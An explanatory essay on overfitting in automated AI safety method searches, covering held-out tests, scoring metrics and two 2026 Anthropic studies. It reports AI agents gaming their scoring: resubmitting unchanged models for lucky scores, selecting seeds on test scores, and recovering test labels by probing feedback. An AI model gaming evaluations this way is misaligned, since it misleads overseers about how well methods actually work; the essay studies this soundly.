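# Overfitting or limited scope: interpreting a method that fails on distant held-out tests

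## How method searches are scored on held-out data

Held-out data are examples that the builders of a machine-learning system set aside during development and later use to test it. They are needed because a system can score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing them. In AI safety research, the test is often of a method for training a language model to behave better or for detecting when it behaves badly. Researchers find such methods by trying many, scoring each and keeping the best, and AI agents now run these searches largely on their own. Sometimes the winning method does well on the data that guided the search and on similar held-out data, but fails on a different family of models or a different type of task. This failure has several possible explanations, and how much of the original result to keep depends on which is correct.

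### Testing a model and testing a method

A trained model is fixed, so anyone can estimate a particular spam filter's error rate by running it on fresh emails and counting the mistakes. A method for building spam filters is harder to evaluate because it produces a different filter from each training set, and people publish methods so that others can apply them to new data.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the difference as two quantities. Let P be the source of the data, A the algorithm, and f the model that A produces from a training set of n examples. Then:

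risk of f = average loss of f on a new example from P

risk of A = average of the risk of f over all training sets of size n from P

Papers often make a claim about an algorithm A and support it by measuring f, the model that A produced from one training set. Luo and Barber point out that a researcher who demonstrates a new algorithm on one dataset is implicitly claiming that it will do well on others too. They prove that a test that can only run A and observe the results cannot estimate A's risk well unless the available data are many times larger than n, the training set size. Measuring the risk of f takes only a holdout of reasonable size.

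Safety methods pose a harder problem than Luo and Barber's, in which the source P never changes. Researchers may develop a technique for reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong) on a model with two billion parameters, but they want to know how it would affect much larger models in conversations unlike any of the test questions. Adding test questions does not help much, because ten thousand questions put to a single model give a precise estimate for that model but still sample only one model.

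### The search loop

In a method search, the searcher repeatedly proposes a method, applies it, scores the result on development data and revises the method based on the score, then selects the method that scored highest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the version that AI agents run. The agent has a training set and a validation set. At each of T steps, it edits a training script, trains a model and asks for feedback on that model from the validation set. After the last step, it reports its best model and that model's validation error. The quantity of interest is the difference between the reported model's true error and its validation error.

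The AI company Anthropic published two method searches in 2026, both using agents built on its Claude models and called automated alignment researchers (AARs). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), nine agents worked in parallel, shared findings on a forum, and sent their predictions to a remote scoring service as often as they liked. The search in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) was more structured. Five agents read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. Each agent then picked a method, wrote a short paper about it before any results existed, passed a monitor's check of its code, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and handed the trained model to a separate evaluator. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.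 This second study also appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The best score from such a loop is too high on average, even if nobody cheats, partly because of noise. Chen and colleagues warn that their winning figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards". If 150 methods all have a true score of 50, and each evaluation adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will average about 58, almost 8 points too high. The winner is no better than the other methods, so a second evaluation on fresh data will bring its score back to around 50.

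The rest of the excess comes from methods that do fit the development data better, but for reasons peculiar to those data. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, gives a small example. A coding agent used results from six models to choose 32 of 107 tasks, such that a model's score on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The seventh model was harder to predict from the start, so the search caused only part of the final gap, but predictions improved only for the six.

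Human researchers produce the same inflation. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, examined methods for cleaning up data from DNA methylation chips. In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In later comparisons by people with no stake in either method, they won 64.3% of the time. Researchers tune their own method more carefully, look for a bug when it does badly, and may report only the variant that happened to do best. The new methods still won more than half of the later comparisons, so they were apparently an improvement, but a smaller one than their inventors reported.

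The evidence is less settled on how much AI agents inflate validation scores. Bertran and colleagues observe that machine-learning benchmarks have stayed informative through years of reuse. When they told their own agents to try a range of approaches, the agents mostly found strategies that a fresh agent could reproduce without any validation scores. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score exceeded the holdout score by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Earlier work on data-science competitions had found that agents' medal rates would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points if they could choose their final entry by test score instead of validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) fixed the data splits, removed scoring from the agents' control, and used one set of labels to guide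 the search and another to choose the final entry. They concluded that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, had caused most of the earlier losses.

### Development set, near holdout and far holdout

The development set consists of the data, models and tasks whose scores guide the search. A near holdout is test data the search has not seen, drawn from the same or a very similar source. A far holdout changes something larger, such as the model family, the dataset or the type of task.

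*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows all of these in a study of lie detectors for language models. The detectors include probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The development set holds 3,000 answers to trivia questions from models instructed either to be honest or to lie, with ten instructions of each sort. The researchers used it to choose settings such as which layer of the model to read. The near holdout has about 5,000 answers to other trivia questions, under 64 new instructions of each sort. For the far holdout, they trained models to hide something, such as a model that assumes the user is female and denies it when asked. One probe design from earlier research had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the near holdout and 0.52 on the far one. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing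 gives 0.5. The researchers trained the probe afresh for every model, so these scores test the recipe for building a probe.

A far holdout can also test one fitted detector on models it was not built for. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies from one model family and applied it to two other families without retraining. The mean AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, was 0.933. It fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The experiments are small, and Nyoma cautions that a related probe, for which every lie came from the same roleplay prompt, may have learned to detect the prompt. Even so, they illustrate that a new model family need not be the hardest change. Lies instilled by training may be further from the development set than another company's model is.

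Tests described as "held-out" also differ in how far they are from the data used to develop a method. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on a held-out test split for two Llama models. Most of the deceptive answers in that split came from models instructed to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 were spontaneous for the smaller model, and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. The detector caught the instructed lies almost perfectly but could barely tell the spontaneous ones from the truth. Because the AUCs pooled both kinds, success on the near holdout (instructed lies) hid failure on the far one (spontaneous lies). Chen and colleagues also use "held-out benchmark" for tests at quite different distances. For power seeking, it means unseen games from a collection of text adventures that the agents were already optimizing on.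 For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input, it means a new setting in which the model uses tools.

Methods can also overfit to a distant test set if its scores influence the search. Wen and colleagues built a test set for judging chat responses that included two benchmarks from outside the training source. Their agents could submit to it without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it effectively became a validation set. It therefore belongs to the development set, and the math and coding datasets they tried later were the untouched tests. Chen and colleagues never showed their agents the held-out benchmark, but used it themselves to decide which of the leading methods to test further. They therefore treat it as a validation set for that choice and use Petri, a tool that audits a model through invented multi-turn conversations,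 as the final test.

### The two scores

Performance gap recovered (PGR) comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI of how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels some data, mistakes included. A stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. Another copy of the strong model trains on the correct labels, to show what it could have done with perfect supervision. Then

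PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the fully supervised student 80% and the weakly supervised student 75%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If the weakly supervised student gets only 55% on another task, and the other two scores are the same, PGR is −5/20, or −0.25. It is negative because the student did worse than its teacher.

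Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout.

PGR is unreliable when its denominator, the gap between teacher and ceiling, is small. This is a particular risk on a far holdout, where nobody has arranged for the gap to be large. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a chance change of one point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling. For example, a teacher at 70%, a ceiling at 65% and a student at 60% would give a PGR of 2, even though the student scored worst of the three. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, it set aside four of its 25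 datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them. Results on the others varied strongly from one dataset to the next, and none of the group's modifications to the training helped consistently.

Headroom closed is the measure that Chen and colleagues use, and Anthropic's summary for general readers calls it the percentage of the safety gap closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

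The baseline is the target model's score before the method is applied, and the optimum is the benchmark's maximum score, 1. A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, of the gap between baseline and optimum. If it falls from 0.40 to 0.31 on another benchmark, the result is −0.09/0.60, or −0.15, which means the training has made the model less safe by that measure.

During the search, Chen and colleagues combine scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, but set the total to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and −0.15 therefore gets zero, although its ordinary average is about 0.48. PGR and headroom scores are not interchangeable, because the top of the PGR scale is the level a real model reached with correct labels, while the top of the headroom scale is a perfect score, which perhaps no model can reach.

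### A high near score and a low far score

Wen and colleagues found an idea that carried over from chat to math but failed on code. Suppose a search ends with a more extreme case, a method that scores 0.75 on the near holdout and −0.25 on the far one. What would we learn about the search and the method?

The search may have overfitted, in which case much of the gain came from accidents of the development set and would vanish on a fresh one from the same source. A high score on a near holdout is some evidence against this, if the holdout was not used in the search. The method may instead have a limited scope. For example, it might work only where the strong model's unaided guesses are already fairly good, and the distant setting might not meet that condition. The test may also have been faulty, because someone adapted the method badly to the new setting or because the labels there were wrong.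 Cooney and colleagues take the risk of wrong labels seriously, because a model that has learned to say something false may have come to believe it, and a lie detector would then be correct not to flag the statement.

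## Two automated searches and their results on distant tests

In both of Anthropic's 2026 studies, AI agents searched for safety methods and people then tried the winning methods in new settings. In April, Wen and colleagues reported mixed results. Their best method worked almost as well on math as on the chat data that guided the search, and about half as well on code. Another method failed on code, and a trial on a commercial model produced no measurable gain. In August, Chen and colleagues reported that gains carried over to new tests and larger models for all ten problems they studied. The two teams tried different kinds of transfer and ran their searches differently, so the August results don't show that the later team fixed whatever went wrong in April.

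### The April search

Wen and colleagues worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, a problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. Their teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both open models, with roughly 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. They chose this pair because the student could do much better than the teacher, the teacher still did better than guessing, and a training run took less than two hours.

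Every question in the study has two possible answers. On the chat data, the model reads two replies to a user and picks the better one. On the math and coding data, it judges whether a proposed solution is correct. The agents searched using only the chat data. The team kept math and coding for later because its agents had found ways to score well on both without using the teacher's labels or the student's abilities. On math, for example, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one.

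Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand. These were training on all the teacher's labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, drawing out the student's own judgments without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat.

The team then started nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. It gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and let the agents plan the rest of their work, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes. The starting points mattered, because agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and finished at a little under three times the human figure. The team kept the correct labels outside the agents' workspaces.

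After five days and a combined 800 hours of work by the nine agents, the best PGR on chat was 0.97, close to the level of a student trained on correct labels. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison between 0.97 and 0.23 is not quite even. The humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also received scores on the chat test data throughout, so 0.97 is a development score and is probably too high by an unknown amount. But that error would have to be very large to explain the gap of 0.74.

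Most of the agents' methods are ways to work out which of the teacher's labels to trust. Overlap density, which reached 0.75, uses the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. If the model represents two questions similarly but the teacher labeled them differently, at least one label is suspect. The method scores every example on this and three related signals, then trains the student on the better half. The EM posterior method, which reached 0.78, uses the strong model's guesses from before training to correct the teacher's labels. Both methods need the strong model to have useful information about the task before training, and a model that has such information about chat replies may not have it about computer programs.

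### From chat to math, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on math and coding. They allowed themselves to retune settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove any part of a method. Both datasets come with their own training data for teacher and student, so this tested the methods rather than a model already trained on chat. They also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using the company's production training system.

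The table combines the PGRs Anthropic published for math and coding with the figures Wen and colleagues gave for chat and Sonnet 4. A dash means there is no figure under that method's name.

| Test | What differs from the search | Top method | Second method | EM posterior method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Nothing (agents saw these scores) | 0.97 | – | 0.78 |
| Math | Task and data | 0.94 | 0.75 | – |
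| Code | Task and data | 0.47 | Made results worse | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Models, data and training system | – | – | +0.5 points, within noise |

The tests in these rows are distant in different ways, so they can't be placed on a single scale. Math and coding change the task but keep the same two Qwen models. The Sonnet 4 trial also used preferences between chat replies, so its task is the same, but nearly everything else changed. The last row also has different units. The half-point is a gain on a held-out evaluation, and converting it to a PGR would require the scores of a weak teacher and a fully supervised student.

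The top method kept almost all of its score on math but lost half of it on code, where it scored 0.47. Anthropic counts both results as successes because 0.47 is still double the human baseline. The second method relies on the strong model's unaided predictions. It succeeded on math but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

It is not entirely clear what the second method was. Anthropic calls the pair the agents' two highest-performing methods. Wen and colleagues call them two representative ideas, say one was the top scorer, and do not name the other. Their description of the unnamed method fits the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78 on chat. But they also describe a method that scored 0.93 on chat, so the EM posterior method cannot have been the second best. Either the second method was something else or Anthropic's ranking is imprecise.

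The accounts also disagree about the Sonnet 4 trial. According to Anthropic's summary, the team tried the agents' "most effective method" on that model. The technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as EM posterior, which scored well below the best method on chat. The technical report is more specific and comes from the people who ran the trial, so it is probably right. In that case, the trial gives no information about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

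The EM posterior method depends on how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to the other. In the trial, Wen and colleagues measured this by having the model choose A or B in a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces) and comparing the probabilities of the two letters. On the production data, the measured preferences were too weak to show which labels needed correcting. The team suspects "an elicitation failure on our part" rather than a fundamental limit. It had not tried letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities the model gives to longer stretches of text. Anthropic adds that the trial covered only one idea.

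They also conclude, more broadly, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they were found on. A method will transfer only if the new setting has the same structure.

The Sonnet 4 trial can't easily support both conclusions. If the team measured the model's preferences badly, Sonnet 4 may have had the structure the method needs, and we learn almost nothing from the trial about how widely the method works. If better measurement would also have found weak preferences, the method did reach a limit. A second trial with a better way of asking about preferences could separate these possibilities, but the team reports only one trial. For now, the failure on code is better evidence for the broader lesson, because the researchers measured a difference between the datasets there. A result within noise is also compatible with a small real improvement.

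Both accounts recommend that future searches use several datasets and domains at once. Wen and colleagues add that researchers should test the resulting ideas on entirely new datasets.

### The August search

Chen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the April study, built their search around several benchmarks. They ran it separately for each of ten alignment failures, which are types of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure. In each run, the agents, now built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a way to train a small open model to stop the behavior.

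For each failure, the agents optimized the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests by adding a string of characters designed to defeat refusals, by using a roleplay, or by rewording the request. The scores were combined with a geometric mean, so agents gained little by solving one benchmark and ignoring the others. Agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but they never saw the test questions. They could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

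The researchers also chose target models that could be improved, using only those whose starting score on every safety benchmark for that failure was between 0.05 and 0.9. A model scoring above 0.9 had little left to fix, while one scoring below 0.05 might lack an ability the task required, in which case changing its behavior wouldn't help.

They then hid one benchmark for each failure. It had to come from a different domain or use fresh scenarios, but involve the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks. For example, they think lying under pressure and lying on instruction involve different mechanisms, so a fix for one might not fix the other. Since their scored deception benchmarks measured lying under pressure, the hidden one had to as well.

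The table gives each search's best score, using the figures Chen and colleagues published with the paper's first release and their later changes. "Reward hacking" here means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

| Alignment failure | Model used in the search | Headroom closed | What is new in the hidden benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics | Qwen 4B (2×) |
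| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | A different incentive to deceive | Gemma 9B (4.5×) |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | The model uses tools | Qwen 4B (2×) |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | Olmo 7B (1.8×) |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations | Phi 14B (2×) |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | A different regulation (the EU's GDPR) | Phi 14B (3.7×) |
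| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Unseen text-adventure games | Phi 14B (4.7×) |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | Llama 8B (2.7×) |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Science questions | Phi 14B (2×) |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | A new dataset with pushback over several turns | Qwen 4B (2×) |

Each percentage is the best development score among 44 to 221 methods. On the hidden benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held when the researchers applied their chosen methods to larger models. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, including the largest change in size, from Llama 3B to Phi 14B. In Petri audits of one, three or five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation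 length.

However, training weakened some general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their test could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lowered grade-school math scores by 10 points. Each of these drops is within the margin of error, but instruction-following scores are unlikely to have fallen for all ten methods by chance.

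### How the tests chose the reported methods

The three distant tests in the August study differ in how independent they are of the choice of method. In the hidden-benchmark comparison, the researchers tested whichever method led on the scored benchmarks. The ten-for-ten result is a fair test of the search because the hidden scores did not influence that choice.

Chen and colleagues report that, for the audits and the larger models, the researchers used hidden scores to choose among the top three methods on the leaderboard. This slightly inflates the chosen method's hidden score. If three equally good methods were each measured with a noise of 3 points, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average, compared with almost 8 points for the best of 150.

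The main result on larger models shows that the method works on another model, but it reuses the hidden benchmark, on which the method had already done well. Petri gives cleaner evidence because it played no part in choosing the method. The researchers also ran it on the larger models, where the trained versions scored as safe as the untrained ones or safer. But the auditor's instructions target the same mechanism as the benchmarks, so a good Petri score for deception is still evidence about lying under pressure.

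In another part of the study, agents optimized the Petri score directly on the model they were trying to improve. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours they closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the released model. The researchers also ran week-long searches of this kind on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. These runs show that agents can search on large models, which would make transfer from small ones less necessary. Unlike the Sonnet 4 trial, they don't test transfer, and Petri was part of their development set.

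The same caution applies to the comparison with human researchers. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%. But each person had only one attempt per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, and the comparison used the benchmarks the agents had been optimizing.

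### Comparing the two designs

The success counts alone are weak evidence that the August methods transferred better than the April ones. Both teams count a transfer as a success if the method beats a baseline, which is much easier than keeping most of the original gain. By that standard, three of the four April transfers to math and coding succeeded, as did all ten August transfers to hidden benchmarks. If the one failure were equally likely to be any of these fourteen transfers, it would fall in the April study 29% of the time.

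The two studies also tested transfer over different distances. In the August study, the hidden benchmark always measured the same kind of misbehavior as the scored ones. The nearest equivalent in the April study is the part of the chat test data that came from outside the training source, and the agents received scores that included it. The April method failed when the task changed from judging chat replies to judging code. The August study had no comparable test, such as applying a method developed against sycophancy to hallucination.

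The August evidence on changes of model is much stronger, with ten transfers to five larger models compared with a single trial on Sonnet 4. But the methods differ in how much adapting they need. An August method is a program that trains whatever model it receives. About three quarters of the proposed methods build some of their training data from that model's own answers, so they can produce new data to match a new model. When Wen and colleagues moved their method to a production training system, it depended on how well they could read the new model's preferences, which left more room for mistakes. Their move from a 4-billion-parameter model to a commercial one was also a large step, while the largest increase in model size in August was a factor of 4.7.

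The tasks may also matter. In April, the student had to learn from a teacher that was often wrong, so the methods needed another source of information to find the errors. In August, the agents could write rules for good behavior or have the target model produce better answers itself. Methods like those from April may depend more on what a particular model already knows about a particular subject.

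The two searches also differed in how agents got scores. The April agents sent in predictions and could ask for a PGR at any time. The August agents had to submit a trained model after a monitor had approved the code, and the researchers treated resubmitting an unchanged model as cheating. These rules gave the August agents fewer chances to benefit from noise in the scores. The August agents also used a newer Claude model and began by surveying earlier research.

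Any of these differences, or the larger number of benchmarks, could have helped. Separating their effects requires searches that differ in only one respect. Chen and colleagues tested the number of benchmarks by running searches on a single benchmark with nearly the same setup. The winners of those searches did not reliably improve results on the other benchmarks.

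## Overfitting by a search, and direct tests for it

Many people would say that the single-benchmark searches by Chen and colleagues overfitted, which could mean either of two faults. The winning method may have fitted the particular couple of hundred questions in the benchmark, or it may do well on any question of that kind and badly on every other kind. Search overfitting refers only to the first fault, and the gain it produces would disappear on a fresh development set from the same source.

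Suppose a search raises a model's score from 40 to 70 on its development questions. The researchers then draw new questions from the same source, and the trained model scores 62. Of the 30-point gain, 8 points were search overfitting and 22 were real, at least for that source. This calculation doesn't use the model's score on any distant task.

What counts as the source matters, because a development set includes models as well as questions, and each August search on a single failure trained only one model. A gain that depended on some quirk of Qwen 2B would hold on any number of new questions but vanish on a new model. That could also be called overfitting if the model is treated as one draw from a population of small open models, although nobody chooses models at random and there are few to choose from. In practice, researchers draw new questions, so direct tests mostly check for overfitting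 to the questions.

### The best of many noisy scores

A search can overfit even if nobody reacts to a score. The earlier example of 150 equally good methods works just as well if a team writes all of them down in advance and tests each one once. In general, for equally good methods,

expected excess of the winner = σ × c(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, k is the number of methods, and c(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. c(k) is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.65 for 150 and 3.24 for 1,000. If σ is 2 points, the best of 10 methods looks about 3 points better than it is, the best of 150 about 5 points better, and the best of 1,000 between 6 and 7 points better. Using four times as many test questions would halve the noise, which would reduce this excess more than cutting the search from 150 methods to 10.

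Noise of 2 points is a reasonable guess for the August study, whose benchmarks average about 200 test examples. A model that answers half of 200 questions correctly has a standard error of 3.5 points, and averaging four such benchmarks reduces this to about 1.8. Converting the scores to headroom closed raises the standard error again, because the conversion divides by a number smaller than 1.

The excess is usually smaller in real searches. Methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise is still 2, the best of 150 methods scores only about 1 point too high. Methods are also often similar. When two methods give the same answers to most of the questions, their scores contain similar noise, so choosing the higher one adds little to the excess.

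This is the upward bias that Chen and colleagues warned of. An excess of 5 points would explain little of their result for deception, where the winner closed 82% of the headroom, but about a fifth of the gain for sycophancy, where it closed 26%.

Some agents deliberately tried to exploit the noise. A monitor checked 1,601 methods from the August study and confirmed cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted a model it had already scored, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". With noise of 2 points, the best of five evaluations of the same model would be about 2.3 points too high on average. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method, so the published results do not depend on them.

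In the April study, agents tried different random seeds in the hope of a lucky score. A seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces a slightly different model with each seed. In what Wen and colleagues call an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test set, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

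A seed may score high because it was lucky on those test questions or because it produced a better model, which would keep its advantage on fresh questions. But the next person to apply the method will get an ordinary seed, so even a real advantage belongs to one trained model and should not count as evidence for the method.

### Fitting the feedback

Adaptive overfitting happens when the searcher uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. It can be far worse than the overfitting that comes from choosing the best option on a fixed list. On a true-or-false test with 200 questions, an agent that submits 200 sets of random guesses and keeps the best one will score about 60%. An agent that instead submits one set of guesses, then changes a single answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls, will know every label after about 200 submissions and can score 100%. Both agents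 used about the same number of scores, and neither learned anything about the subject.

Agents in the April study did a small version of this. They picked the five test predictions they estimated to be most uncertain, and recovered the labels by trying both answers for each and comparing the PGRs. Wen and colleagues considered limiting the number of submissions, but only a limit of around 10 over hundreds of hours of searching suppressed such tricks. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used them.

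Ordinary tuning is a milder form of the same process. A researcher who sees a half-point improvement from longer training keeps the change, then looks for another half point. Each decision is partly a response to luck, and later decisions build on earlier ones. The total overfitting depends on how much information about the test set gets into the final method, which is hard to work out from the number of attempts alone.

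### Three parts of a drop in score

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same popular test sets for almost a decade, which made adaptive overfitting seem likely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr for images from a similar period and gave online workers nearly the same labeling task as the original. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

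They split such a drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its source. In terms of accuracy,

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, acc(S) − acc(D), is the amount by which tuning on S has made the model look better than it is on the source as a whole. The distribution gap, acc(D) − acc(D′), is nonzero if the new source is harder or easier than the old one. The generalization gap, acc(D′) − acc(S′), is only sampling error, because nobody tuned a model on S′.

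Sampling error could not explain the ImageNet drop, since with 10,000 new images it was about one point either way. The adaptivity and distribution gaps are harder to tell apart because testing a single model reveals only their sum. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models from different years. Later models came after more years of tuning on the old test set, so if adaptive overfitting were the cause, they should have lost more accuracy on the new one.

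Models that did better on the old test set lost slightly less accuracy on the new one. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the old test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the ImageNet models, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, compared with 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The progress was real, and most of the drop apparently came from the distribution gap.

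This comparison would miss overfitting if tuning had raised every model's score by about the same amount, because early and late models would then drop equally. Ruling this out requires a new test set with no distribution gap, and Recht and colleagues found it "astonishingly hard" to recreate the original distributions. They could move average accuracy by 14 points just by changing how they chose images from the same pool of candidates.

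Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the new images were chosen. To match the difficulty of the two test sets, Recht's team had measured how often workers agreed that an image showed its labeled object. They used at least ten workers per image, and ten votes give a noisy estimate. Most Flickr candidates were less clear than the ImageNet images, so when a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both got eight votes out of ten, the Flickr score was more likely to overstate the image's clarity by chance. This is the same effect as the best-of-150 effect, but it comes from selecting images rather than methods.

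In the original measurements, average agreement was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the new set. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes per image and found agreement of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set, so the new set was harder than it had seemed. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of that remainder, as could other differences between the two sets.

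Setting aside a random part of the data before a search begins is much easier. The held-out part then has the same distribution as the rest, so any drop in performance larger than sampling error is overfitting. Chen and colleagues' power-seeking holdout, which uses unseen text adventures, comes close to this.

The competition platform Kaggle has long split its test data this way. Contestants see their scores on a public part during the competition, and their scores on a private part determine the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little or no adaptive overfitting. Where the best entries may have overfit, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, even though some competitions received tens of thousands of submissions.

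Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had noticeably larger gaps. One of the five used a non-random split, and the other four had small test sets. One of those four test sets had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller.

These findings are reassuring about how people used large benchmarks in the 2010s, but less so about current method searches. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, but the August benchmarks average about 200. An AI agent can also look for weaknesses in a scoring system more persistently than most contestants would.

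### The compression test

Overfitting may be rare because successful methods are simple. A researcher may have looked at thousands of scores, but the resulting method is often a short recipe, such as a standard network with a particular optimizer and learning rate. A short recipe has little room to encode accidental features of a test set. Bertran and colleagues turned this idea into a test that relies on an AI agent's ability to start again with no memory.

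The test uses three agents, all built on Claude Opus. The explorer runs the search as usual, with scores from a validation set. Whenever it reaches a new best score, the compressor reads its logs and code and describes the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. The reproducer is a fresh agent that gets this prompt and the training data. It has no access to the validation set or the explorer's code and logs, and it may not tune anything. If the model it builds does as well as the explorer's on the validation set, the method did not need detailed knowledge of that set. If it does much worse, either the explorer's gain came from chance features of the validation set or the prompt left out something important.

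The researchers tried this on eight datasets. Two were tables, one on people's incomes and the other of artificial gene measurements. The others covered the sentiment of short texts, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modeling, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. This last task resembles the chat task in the April study.

The explorers reached 41 new best scores. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it in 38 of those cases. The three failures were on image classification, where the short prompts left out details the reproducer needed. In a more extreme trial, a language-modeling method with about 30 non-default settings could still be reproduced when its description was compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

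The prompts did carry information. Reproducers with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer had at the start of its search. A lucky random seed would easily fit in a prompt, but it would probably still fail the test, because the reproducer writes its own code and the same seed would lead to a different model.

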